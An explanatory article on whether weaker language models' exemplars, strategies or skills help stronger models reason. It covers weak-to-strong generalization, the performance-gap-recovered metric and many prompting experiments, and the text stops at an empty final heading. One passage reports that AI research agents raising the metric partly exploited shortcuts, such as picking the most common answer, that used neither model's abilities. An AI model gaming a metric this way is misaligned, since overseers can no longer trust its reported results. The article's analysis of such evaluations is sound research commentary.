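# Can a weaker model's examples help a stronger model reason?

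## The question and how a gain is measured

A language model often answers a question better when its prompt first shows similar questions with their solutions. Either people or another language model can write those solutions. In some experiments, solutions written by a weaker model have improved a stronger model's answers, even though the stronger model could write better examples for itself. Other experiments have found no effect or worse answers, and the result depends a good deal on which conditions the researchers compared.

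Small models are cheap to run and train, so developers would like to reuse their output in large ones. The question also matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, because a weak model helping a strong one stands in for people who must supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### The terms, through one arithmetic problem

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives a problem in which Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The correct answer for John is 25, but one of the paper's weak models answered 15 because it added 5 to 10 without doubling the 10 first.

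The steps a model writes before its answer (twice 10 is 20, and 5 more makes 25) are its *chain of thought*. A question, its steps and its answer form an *exemplar* when placed in a prompt before a new question. A model works *zero-shot* when its prompt contains no exemplars. *In-context learning* is a change in the model's answers caused by exemplars in the prompt. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged, so the effect lasts only while the exemplars are in the prompt. In *fine-tuning*, the developer changes the weights by training the model further on many such solutions, until it tends to produce text like them without examples in the prompt.

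The *generator* is the model that writes the examples, solutions or hints, and the *solver* is the model that uses them to answer the test question. *Weak* and *strong* describe how accurate each model is on the task when it works alone. Larger models are usually stronger, but not always.

Suppose a solver reads the faulty roommate solution as an exemplar and then solves a new word problem correctly, including a step that requires doubling. It cannot have learned to double from a solution that omits that step. More likely, it learned from the exemplar to write steps before the answer, or to put only a number on the last line.

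### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

That case is *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, whereas *teaching* gives it an ability it lacked. The difference is hard to observe. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same zero-shot score, and that in both cases accuracy can rise with more training data.

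Their proposal for fine-tuning is to count information instead. Go through the training examples in order, and before training on each one, record how many bits the model needs to encode the correct label (few if it already rated that label probable, many if it did not). Add these up, then subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

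Here ℓ is the loss on example *i* just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new data. The remainder, called the *excess description length*, is the predictive information that the weights gained from the data. Bringing out a latent ability may take very little of this information. Donoway and colleagues also use toy models to separate out the learning of an answer format, which can raise scores early in training without any new ability. For example, a model that works out 25 but gives it in the middle of a sentence may score zero with an automatic grader until it learns where to put the number.

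Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line by what a model can reach. Nearly every string of text has some tiny probability under a language model, so asking whether a correct answer is strictly possible gets nowhere. They ask whether the model can produce it within a finite budget of samples, search and training. Making a reachable answer more likely is elicitation; bringing an unreachable one within reach is what they call creation. When training rewards good answers but holds the model close to its starting point, the ideal result is a reweighting of the old probabilities:

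q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

The parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original probabilities. If a right answer appears in 1% of samples and a wrong one in the other 99%, the right answer becomes the more likely one once its reward is higher by more than β · ln 99, or about 4.6β. The benchmark score can then jump even though the model could already produce the answer. The natural way to check for this is to sample the model repeatedly before training. The result still depends on the number of samples, since an answer that ten samples miss may appear in a thousand. Li and Liu offer their notion of a boundary on what a model can produce as a diagnostic idea, without a unique way to estimate it.

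Both frameworks concern training, where the weights change, but the distinction between teaching a skill and eliciting it matters just as much for prompts. A weak generator can't easily teach a skill it lacks, so elicitation is the first explanation to consider when its text helps. But teaching is also possible, because a model with lower overall accuracy may still have facts or a method that the solver lacks.

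### Three routes for weak text

The simplest way to use a weaker model's examples is to put them in the stronger model's prompt. Yang and colleagues drew four solutions at random from a weak model's output and placed them before the test question, without checking that they were correct. *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that shows the solver weak models' mistakes, each with a critique. A different model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the critiques, so the weak models alone don't account for any gain.

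Text from a weak model can also serve as training data. The developer fine-tunes the strong model on the weak model's labels or full solutions. The weak model is not used at test time, but its errors may have affected the strong model's weights.

*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method in which the two models take turns within one line of reasoning. The strong model starts, the weak model continues, and they alternate until the strong model gives the final answer. The models exchange only text, so they can come from different developers and split words into tokens differently. The weak model's mistakes pose a different risk here than in exemplars. Weak exemplars concern other questions, so a solver may follow their layout and ignore their arithmetic. In a shared chain of thought, a mistake is about the question under test, and the solver has to notice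 it and backtrack.

### Weak-to-strong generalization and the performance gap recovered

This research takes its name from experiments that OpenAI published in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used existing models to study how people might supervise systems that outperform them. They had a small model supervise a larger one, in place of a human. In a companion post, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI said it hoped imperfect supervision might be enough to bring out what a strong pretrained model knows, since the model does not need to learn the task from scratch. A forum post of November 2025, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, calls the approach "reverse distillation", because in ordinary distillation a smaller model trains on the output of a larger one.

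Burns and colleagues began by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels, which gave them the weak supervisor. They had it label a fresh set of examples and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, errors included. They then fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with good supervision, and called the result the strong ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, relates the three accuracies. As an equation, in the form that *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses, with its terms spelled out:

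PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model scores 50%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 68%, and the ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (68 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 18/30 = 0.6. This means weak supervision has closed 60% of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling. PGR is 0 if the strong model only matches the weak model and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

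The experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, with pretraining compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. Results differed sharply by task. On 22 text-classification datasets, the strong student recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors, and often over half when the student was largest. On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when the two models were close in size. On reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of several chatbot replies people will prefer, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.

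An extra training term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels, helped a great deal on text classification. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. This fits the idea of elicitation, since the term adds no information about the task. It also fits what Burns and colleagues saw during ordinary training. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as the student began to copy its supervisor's errors. Later researchers developed a theory of why a student would stop short of full imitation.

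PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) covers image tasks in which the supervisor's training data differ from the data it labels for the student. On 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, which makes PGR negative. PGR can exceed 1 because the ceiling comes from one particular way of training the strong model, and a student trained another way can beat it. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) adapts PGR to reasoning, with a ceiling set by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and some students of weak models beat that ceiling. Small differences in score also change PGR a lot when the weak model is close to the ceiling. If the weak model scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, one percentage point changes PGR by 0.5.

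Researchers still use the measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a team of AI agents at Anthropic try to raise PGR on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, whereas two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods. But when Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, the gain was half a percentage point, within the noise. Another of the agents' methods relied heavily on the strong model's own zero-shot predictions. It worked on a mathematics dataset but failed on a coding one, where those predictions were much worse. On the mathematics and coding data, the agents also found shortcuts that used neither model's abilities, such as picking the most common answer. A high PGR therefore does not show that the weak model's information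 produced the gain.

### What to compare when the examples sit in the prompt

On seven of the text-classification tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried prompting the strong model instead of fine-tuning it, using five examples labeled by the weak supervisor. Small students did poorly with these prompts. The largest students did at least as well with them as after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence term was still generally better. Correct labels in the prompt worked better than weak ones. The examples contained labels but no reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about faulty chains of thought. Burns and colleagues also suspected that the models had seen similar tasks in pretraining, and that this raised the prompting results more than the fine-tuning results.

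They plotted zero-shot accuracy beside these results. A prompting study needs this baseline, which PGR does not include. In the earlier example with 50, 68 and 80%, PGR would still be 0.6 if the 68% came from a strong solver with weak exemplars in its prompt. But if the same solver scores 70% with no exemplars, the weak exemplars have lowered its accuracy by two percentage points.

Liang and colleagues supply a real case from their shared-reasoning method. On 128 mathematics questions the weak model alone scored 81.3%, the strong model alone 96.9%, and the strong model taking turns with the weak one, before any training of the weak one for the role, 93.0%. Treat the strong model's solo score as the ceiling and PGR comes to 0.75, for a procedure that made the strong model worse. (The loss amounts to five questions, with one sampled answer to each, so its exact size means little.)

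A prompting experiment needs to run the same solver on the same test questions under several different prompts. In an invented example, the weak generator scores 50% alone, and the solver scores 74% with the generator's exemplars.

| Prompt given to the solver | Solver's accuracy | Gain or loss from using weak exemplars instead |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars (zero-shot) | 70% | +4 |
| Human exemplars | 73% | +1 |
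| The solver's own exemplars | 76% | −2 |
| Exemplars from a strong model | 78% | −4 |

A result of 74% is a gain of four points or a loss of four, depending on which row it is compared with. With a ceiling of 80%, its PGR would be 0.8, but the solver would already have a PGR of 0.67 without any help.

The zero-shot row shows whether the weak exemplars help at all, but it is the easiest row to beat because any exemplars show the expected format. Yang and colleagues left the zero-shot score of their strong model, Llama2-70b, out of their main results because it was far below the score with weak exemplars. Such a large gain could come from the worked reasoning or just from the format, and the zero-shot comparison cannot separate the two. It helps if the zero-shot prompt at least asks for step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the measured gain includes any improvement that adding that one sentence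 would have produced.

Comparing the weak model's exemplars with the solver's own, called *self-generated exemplars*, helps show whether there is any reason to involve the weak model. *Not the Example, but the Process* (2026) distinguishes two ways to use self-generated exemplars. In an *integrated* prompt, the model invents a related problem, solves it and goes straight on to the test question. In a *decoupled* prompt, the finished example appears as if someone had prepared it beforehand. The decoupled version is the like-for-like comparison because exemplars from a weak model always arrive ready-made. The human and strong-model rows show how much the generator's weakness lowers the solver's score, provided that all the exemplars use the same questions. If the questions differ, a better score may come from better-chosen questions.

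The choice of exemplars can matter as much as the model that generates them. Yang and colleagues found that Llama2-70b scored 56.48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when given exemplars from Gemma-2b, which scores 25.17% alone. Selecting the exemplars more carefully raised Llama2-70b's score to 64.06%. So a difference of a few points between two generators is weak evidence that one is better if each is tested with a single set of four or five exemplars.

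A missing baseline can make a result impossible to interpret. On OlympicArena, a much harder set of problems, Llama3-70b scored 8.63% with weak exemplars, below the 11.82% that Llama3-8b-instruct, the model that generated them, scored alone. Yang and colleagues list no zero-shot score for the larger model alongside these. The exemplars may have lowered its score, or it may have been worse than the smaller model at this task from the start, since the smaller model had instruction training.

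Papers tend to headline the comparison that shows the largest gain. Wu and colleagues correctly report improvements of up to 13.4 points for CritICL, which raised Qwen2.5-72B's overall score from 45.8% zero-shot to 59.2%. The overall score is the midpoint between the model's average on two standard mathematics benchmarks and its average on three competition-level ones. With five ordinary correct exemplars, the same model scored 56.3%, which leaves a gain of 2.9 points from the critiques of weak models' errors. Sampling five answers and taking the most common one gave 59.0%, but required more computation.

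*Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (Zhao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) includes nearly all the relevant comparisons. GPT-3.5 answered medical exam questions after seeing worked examples. The researchers supplied the answers in those examples, so the model generating the explanations contributed only the reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 51.2% with explanations from the much smaller Llama2-7B, 55.6% with human explanations and 57.5% with its own. With examples that gave answers but no reasoning, it scored 41.1%, so Llama2-7B's explanations appear to add ten points. But the paper's main results for the MedQA exam set, which contain the same 55.6% and 57.5%, list 52.1% for the no-reasoning prompt and 54.4% for zero-shot step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with Llama2-7B's explanations than with either of these.

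## Prompting experiments that pair generators and solvers of different strength

The GPT-3.5 scores above come from a larger experiment. Zhao and colleagues had five models write explanations for themselves and one another, giving 25 pairings of generator and solver. For any one solver, the pairings differ only in which model wrote the explanations.

### Five models explaining for one another

Zhao and colleagues gave the generator a question from the training data, its answer, and the instruction "Explain how to reach this answer." They discarded any explanation that did not lead the model back to the supplied answer. This check kept 98.3% of GPT-3.5's explanations and about 94% of those by Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B. They then put five questions, each with its explanation and answer, in the solver's prompt before a test question.

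Each row of the table shows the percentage of test questions that one solver got right with explanations from each source. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights, except for Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion.

| Solver | None (answers only) | By humans | By Llama2-7B | By Llama2-13B | By Mistral-7B | By Phi3-mini | By GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.4 | 27.3 | 30.6 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 |
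| Llama2-13B | 31.1 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.8 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 41.1 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Phi3-mini | 49.5 | 53.3 | 49.1 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.1 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 56.9 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 57.5 |

Llama2-13B is much weaker than GPT-3.5 at this task, scoring 35.5% with its own explanations, while GPT-3.5 scores 57.5% with its own. Yet GPT-3.5 scores 56.9% with Llama2-13B's explanations, almost as high as with its own and slightly higher than with human ones. Mistral-7B is a better solver than Llama2-13B, but GPT-3.5 scores 3.4 points lower with Mistral-7B's explanations than with Llama2-13B's. Phi3-mini's explanations also work well for GPT-3.5, but Phi3-mini is not weak at this task despite its small size, since it scores about the same as GPT-3.5 when each uses its own explanations.

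Explanations from a stronger model can make a weak solver much less accurate. Llama2-7B scores 30.6% with its own explanations, 28.4% with none, and 18.1% with GPT-3.5's. The medical questions printed in the paper have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and a solver that merely failed to follow the explanations should score about the same. The 18.1% is well below that, which suggests that many of the answers were unusable, perhaps because the model imitated the long explanations and never chose an option. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues do not break down the errors.

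The damage is also limited to one solver. Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B each lose only 1.1 points when GPT-3.5's explanations replace their own, and both stay well above their scores with answer-only examples. Phi3-mini does a little better with GPT-3.5's explanations than with its own. The other four solvers score highest with their own explanations, though often by a margin too small to trust, since the scores are reported without error margins. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) also reports that self-generated examples work better than a stronger model's.

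### Which dataset, and which baseline

Zhao and colleagues do not name the dataset behind these pairings, but it is almost certainly MedQA, because GPT-3.5's scores with human explanations and with its own match the main results only for that dataset. The 41.1% for answers only is still odd, because it is lower than the same prompt's main result on MedQA, on MedMCQA (another set of medical exam questions, 51.7%) and on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, 46.8%). Zhao and colleagues do not explain why.

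The choice of baseline decides which weak generators helped GPT-3.5 at all:

| Generator | Score | Against 41.1 (answers only, same table) | Against 52.1 (answers only, main results) | Against 54.4 (zero-shot step-by-step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 51.2 | +10.1 | −0.9 | −3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 | +12.4 | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 56.9 | +15.8 | +4.8 | +2.5 |

Only Llama2-13B's gain holds up against both of the stronger baselines, and it shrinks to 1.7 points against Auto-CoT, a prompting method that uses GPT-3.5's own zero-shot reasoning as exemplars (55.2%). That is close to the variation to expect from prompt wording. When Zhao and colleagues rephrased the request for explanations, GPT-3.5's score with its own explanations changed by up to 1.5 points on MedQA and 2.4 on MedMCQA.

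If something lowered GPT-3.5's answers-only score by 11 points, it may also have lowered the answers-only scores of the other four solvers. The paper has no second set of baselines to check those scores against.

The human explanations are also a fairly weak baseline, because the samples contain little reasoning for a model to imitate. Those for MedQA begin "We refer to Wikipedia articles on medicine for help", and one for MedMCQA consists of the answer and a textbook reference.

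### Resemblance to the solver's own text

Zhao and colleagues explain their results with the *encoding specificity hypothesis* from research on human memory, which holds that people recall something more easily when the cue resembles the context in which they learned it. By analogy, an exemplar should work best when it resembles the text the solver saw in training, and the solver's own explanations are the closest available substitute for that text.

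To test this, they measured the overlap between each generator's explanations and the solver's own using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The correlation between overlap and the solver's accuracy was 0.53 for Llama2-7B, 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.81 and 0.88 for the other three solvers. Each correlation is based on at most six generators, including the humans and the solver itself.

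Resemblance between the examples and the solver's own explanations can explain only some of these results. It fits GPT-3.5 doing better with Llama2-13B's explanations, which overlap with its own at 32.6 on a scale of 100, than with Llama2-7B's, which overlap at only 15.2. But human explanations overlap least, at 12.9, and GPT-3.5 did better with them than with those of either 7B model. Resemblance also doesn't explain why Llama2-7B did so much worse as a solver when given GPT-3.5's explanations. Those lowered its score by ten points, while human explanations lowered it by about one, even though the human explanations overlap less with its own (9.3, against 15.2 for GPT-3.5's).

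The correctness of the examples seems to matter very little. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 randomly chosen wrong answers, had it explain them, and put the wrong answers and explanations into its prompt. Accuracy on new questions fell from 56.6% to 56.0% on MedMCQA, from 59.6% to 59.4% on MedQA, and from 59.7% to 59.1% on StrategyQA. Two sample explanations in the paper's appendix don't match their questions. The one under a question about a runner's rib pain discusses antibiotics for a pregnant woman. This is probably a copying error confined to the appendix, but a similar mix-up in the prompts could have gone unnoticed, since wrong explanations lowered accuracy so little.

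GPT-3.5 wrote all of those explanations for itself, so the test does not directly measure the effect of a weak generator's mistakes. Still, replacing right answers with wrong ones lowered GPT-3.5's MedQA score by only 0.2 points, while replacing its own explanations with Llama2-7B's lowered it by 6.3, even with the right answers supplied. Llama2-7B's weakness as a generator probably comes more from how it writes than from medical errors.

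### Teach-Back

A correlation with resemblance could arise because better writers happen to write alike, so Zhao and colleagues changed the resemblance directly, with a procedure they call *Teach-Back*. The solver first explains 500 training questions that are not used as exemplars. The researchers then fine-tune the generator on those explanations and have it write the exemplars for the solver.

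With GPT-3.5 as the solver, tuning raised the score from 53.5% to 61.4% with exemplars from Mistral-7B, from 51.2% to 58.8% with those from Llama2-7B, and from 57.1% to 58.0% with those from Phi3-mini. The two generators with the lowest initial scores gained the most. Tuning also helped in the other direction, when a stronger model generated explanations for a weaker one. Phi3-mini's explanations had lowered Llama2-7B's score to 18.7%, and tuning raised it to 29.7%, close to its score with its own explanations. (The paper gives the gain as 9.0 points, which would make the tuned score 27.7%.) Tuning the small models on their own explanations changed their scores by 0.6 points or less, so extra practice at explaining is unlikely to be the cause of the gains.

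This is good evidence that matching the solver's text helps, but weaker evidence that a weak model contributes anything of its own, because the tuned generator imitates 500 explanations by GPT-3.5. The fair comparison is therefore with GPT-3.5's best result using its own explanations, which was 59.6%. It reached this when the researchers had it write five different explanations for each exemplar and drew one at random. With explanations from the tuned Mistral-7B, it scored 1.8 points higher, and with those from the tuned Llama2-7B, 0.8 points lower. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why an imitation would outdo the original. Later methods such as GRAD skip the imitation and train a small model to write examples that are useful to the solver.

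### Written strategies instead of worked examples

A weak model can also write general guidance for a type of task. This might suit it better, since it would only have to describe the steps, not carry out each one correctly. *StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3, a family of open models of many sizes, on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests for language models. The generator sees three questions with answers and writes a strategy for that kind of task. The solver sees the strategy and a new question, but not the three examples, and must reply with only the final answer.

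Each cell for a solver shows its accuracy, with its consistency in brackets. Consistency is the average share of three attempts at a question that give the most common answer. All figures are percentages.

| | Generator: 1.7B | Generator: 4B | Generator: 8B | Generator: 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness of strategy | 90.98 | 90.03 | 91.57 | 92.98 |
| Correct format | 34.88 | 25.12 | 22.09 | 38.84 |
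| Solver: 1.7B | 14.50 (48.30) | 13.27 (42.44) | 14.57 (45.03) | 13.21 (48.51) |
| Solver: 4B | 18.48 (54.97) | 19.41 (53.66) | 20.86 (56.83) | 20.83 (57.51) |
| Solver: 8B | 15.86 (54.49) | 14.96 (53.98) | 17.74 (54.30) | 16.74 (54.73) |

The 14B model wrote the most concise strategies and kept to the required format most often. Yet every solver was at least as accurate with strategies from the 8B model, which broke the format most often, as with those from the 14B model. Tan and colleagues conclude that more readable strategies do not always work better. But their measures of readability are narrow. The conciseness score drops when a strategy's sentences resemble one another, and the format score records only whether a program could parse the output, so a strategy could score well on both and still be confusing or wrong.

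The other experiments had similar results. A looser prompt for writing strategies raised the format score from 22.79% to 57.38% but lowered accuracy from 20.86% to 16.96%. Fine-tuning the generator on good strategies also improved the format but not accuracy.

For any one solver, scores with the best and worst generators' strategies differ by less than three points. Changing the solver matters more. Unexpectedly, the 4B model beats the 8B model with every generator's strategies, by 2.6 to 4.5 points, so size is a poor guide to strength here. Compared with each solver's own strategies, those from the smallest generator lowered scores only slightly, by 0.9 points for the 4B solver and 1.9 for the 8B solver.

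The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies helped, because it has no scores for solvers working without one. Tan and colleagues report such baselines only for the 8B generator with the 4B solver. In that pairing, a strategy alone scored far higher than the three examples on logic tasks (38.58% against 11.18%) and far lower on numerical ones (15.90% against 34.31%). Asking for step-by-step reasoning, with the examples and no strategy, beat the strategy alone in five of six categories. Combining a strategy with step-by-step reasoning did best in all six, with 55.32% on logic tasks and 69.58% on numerical ones. So a written strategy can improve on step-by-step reasoning alone, but Tan and colleagues tested this only with a generator larger than the solver.

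### Thought cards from Llama2-7B

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Examples*, report a more striking pairing, in which Llama2-7B provides guidance for GPT-4o. Their method, HiAR-ICL, starts from five actions that the researchers defined themselves:

- analyse the problem as a whole
- take a single step
- reason through to the end
- split the problem into smaller ones
- check and revise the work so far

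A model works on 200 practice problems using *Monte Carlo tree search*, a technique from game-playing programs that tries many branching sequences of moves and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The search scores each sequence by how well the resulting answers agree with one another, so it needs no answer key. The method then keeps the best sequence for each problem and groups similar problems into *thought cards*.

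A finished card gives an order of actions, such as "analyse, take one step, reason to the end", and a measure of how complex the matching problems were, but no mathematics. For each test question, the method picks the five cards closest in complexity, and the solver writes solutions that follow them. A separate scoring model picks the best three solutions, and a vote among these decides the answer.

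In the weak-to-strong test, Llama2-7B generated the cards used to prompt GPT-4o. The table compares GPT-4o's results with these cards to its results with three other prompting methods. MATH contains competition problems, and SVAMP contains simple word problems.

| GPT-4o's accuracy (%) | Vote over four ordinary solutions | Llama2-7B's cards | Action sequence written into the prompt | The method's default cards |
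|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K | 94.3 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| SVAMP | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| StrategyQA | 79.5 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 82.2 |

In their weak-to-strong comparison, Wu, Feng and colleagues label the first column as direct chain-of-thought reasoning, but its figures are identical to those they list elsewhere for the vote. This makes the comparison fairer than the label suggests, since HiAR-ICL also chooses among several solutions. The gains are still small. The 2.4-point gain on MATH is 12 of the 500 problems, and the gain on SVAMP is one question.

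Probably little of GPT-4o's improvement comes from Llama2-7B. On three of the four datasets, GPT-4o did better with an action sequence written directly into its instructions than with Llama2-7B's cards, and this required no matching of cards to problems. The researchers devised the actions, so a good part of the benefit may come from telling GPT-4o to plan, divide and check. Choosing among solutions also helps. In tests on the smaller Llama3-8B, picking a solution at random instead of by scoring and voting lowered average accuracy from 75.6% to 70.8%.

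The search did help in those tests, since Llama3-8B's average fell to 65.2% when random sequences of actions replaced the cards. But those cards came from the default procedure, and Wu, Feng and colleagues report no run of GPT-4o with random sequences, so it is unclear whether Llama2-7B's search found anything useful to the stronger model. On MATH, the score was 5.2 points lower with Llama2-7B's cards than with the default ones.

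The evidence that the weak model helps is stronger when Qwen2.5-14B is the solver, at least on StrategyQA. With Llama2-7B's cards, Qwen2.5-14B scored 75.7%, compared with 69.7% with the vote and 72.5% with an action sequence in the prompt. On MATH, it scored 80.0% with the cards, 3.8 points higher than with the vote, but it also scored 80.0% with ordinary exemplars in the prompt.

### Skills that agents write for other agents

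In 2026 much of the work on written guidance concerns *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools. The guidance is a *skill*, a bundle of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads when it is relevant to a task. One agent can write a skill from its own experience and another can use it, so the question of how the generator's strength affects the solver arises again, with far more capable models.

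Strong agents do not always write the best skills. *SkillGen* (2026) covers 120 transfers of skills from one model to another across four benchmarks. In 42% of them, the receiving agent improved by more than five points over having no skill. The best generator on average was Qwen-2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and GPT-5.4-Nano on ScienceWorld. The researchers also count 70% of the transfers as "non-negative", but this measure is generous because it includes skills their procedure rejected, which they counted as causing no change.

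*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that skills drawn from weaker models' experience were better than those drawn from stronger models' experience. The paper suggests that imperfect attempts contain useful information. This is plausible, since an agent that never runs into an obstacle has no reason to write down how to get around it. Pooling several models' experience worked even better, giving 73.1% accuracy, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% when the experience came from a single model.

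All of these gains are relative to having no skill, and another model's skills compare less well with the agent's own. In *CoEvoSkills* (2026), GPT-5.2 passed 29.6% of tasks without skills, 65.0% with skills from Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.8% with its own. *SkillRevise* (2026) has a similar result for four agents on 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved. Opus 4.7 completed 16 of them unaided, 33 with GPT-5.5's skills and 41 with skills revised for Opus itself. The corresponding counts for Qwen-3.6-Plus were 6, 11 and 26. The revisions drew on records of how a skill had worked in practice, so fit to the agent was not their only advantage.

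*WikiSkill* (2026) gives contrary evidence, as transferred skills frequently beat those a model developed for itself. But it also shows how a weak model's guidance can hold back a strong one. Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B included workarounds such as confining Python commands to a single line. These helped the small model avoid errors, but they stopped Gemini-3.5-Flash from writing a complete script that would have done the whole job.

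Skills passed from a strong agent to a weak one fail for a different reason. According to *Skill Transfer* (2026), a strong agent's skill leaves out inspection and checking steps that the strong agent performs without being told. A weak agent follows the text as written and skips them. Llama2-7B may have had a similar problem with GPT-3.5's explanations, but the medical experiment was not designed to detect it.

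### When the weak model attempts the test question itself

Instead of supplying exemplars, strategies or skills, a weak model can try the test question itself and pass its attempt to the solver. A NeurIPS 2024 workshop paper, *Weak-to-Strong In-Context Optimization of Language Model Reasoning*, appears to do this, although it calls the attempts exemplars. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of the small model Gemma-2 2B to reason with varying efficiency, measured by the number of steps. They then gave the copies' responses to Llama-3.1-405B and asked it to produce a better one. The abstract reports a low-cost improvement on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but doesn't give the size of the improvement or the baseline.

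Such a gain would be hard to interpret even with figures, because the solver may be copying an answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave solvers increasingly long portions of another model's reasoning about the same problem. When solvers had to answer at once on AIME, a mathematics competition, most of the benefit came from portions that already stated the answer.

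Copying is also a risk when the attempt is wrong, and the risk grows with the solver's ability. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the solver saw reference answers that were wrong but close. These raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% where it almost never succeeded unaided, but lowered it where the solver was already competent. A strong solver with a weak helper is usually already competent, so the helper's attempts at the test question could easily do more harm than faulty exemplars about other questions.

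How much the text helps also depends on the solver. *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) measures the share of a solver's errors that another model's reasoning corrects. On GSM8K, this share varied by 50 points among seven solvers but by only six points among four generators. Largely the same solvers benefited most whichever generator wrote the reasoning, but the most helpful generator varied widely from solver to solver.

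## Controlled tests of what makes a self-generated example useful

Many solvers do best with exemplars they wrote themselves, so a weak model's exemplars would have to offer something that these don't. Several experiments have tried to find out whether a solver benefits from the content of its own exemplars, which another model might supply just as well, or from the act of writing them, which the solver has to do itself.

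### Analogical prompting

These experiments build on *analogical prompting*, which Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*. The prompt gives the model the test question and asks it to recall three to five related problems, explain how to solve each, and then solve the test question, all in one response. In one test question, a crew of six receives three fish and three steak meals at random, and the model has to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles without replacement. It then solved the test question the same way, as 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

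With GPT-3.5, analogical prompting scored 77.8% on GSM8K, compared with 75.8% for zero-shot step-by-step reasoning and 76.7% for prompting with five solved problems from the training set. On MATH, the three scores were 37.3%, 33.9% and 34.9%. Yasunaga and colleagues reported an average gain of about four points across their tasks and models.

More recent models gain little from the method. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets. On eight models without built-in reasoning, analogical prompting beat direct answering by 4.7 points and a plain request for step-by-step reasoning beat it by 4.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. On four models with built-in reasoning, analogical prompting scored 0.4 points below direct answering. They kept the original template, including some wording meant for mathematics,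 so a tuned version might do better. They also found that the method's score changed by more than 30 points depending on whether the grading program read the first or the last answer in a response, because the response also contains answers to the model's practice problems, so a grading error could easily hide a real gain.

Yasunaga and colleagues warned that the method can fail if the model is too weak to write useful exemplars. They tested four OpenAI models on GSM8K, listed here from weakest to strongest, with accuracy in percent:

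| Model | Zero-shot, step by step | Five fixed exemplars | Five similar problems from the training set | Self-generated exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| text-davinci-001 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 22 | 43 | 47 | 48 |
| text-davinci-003 | 50 | 54 | 57 | 61 |

The two stronger models did better with their own exemplars than with similar problems from the training set, and the two weaker ones did slightly worse. But each model both wrote and used its own exemplars, and text-curie-001 scored only 3% even with correct exemplars chosen for each question, so the quality of the exemplars it wrote can't have been its main problem. These results therefore provide little evidence about how a strong solver would do with text-curie-001's exemplars.

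### Writing an example and reading one

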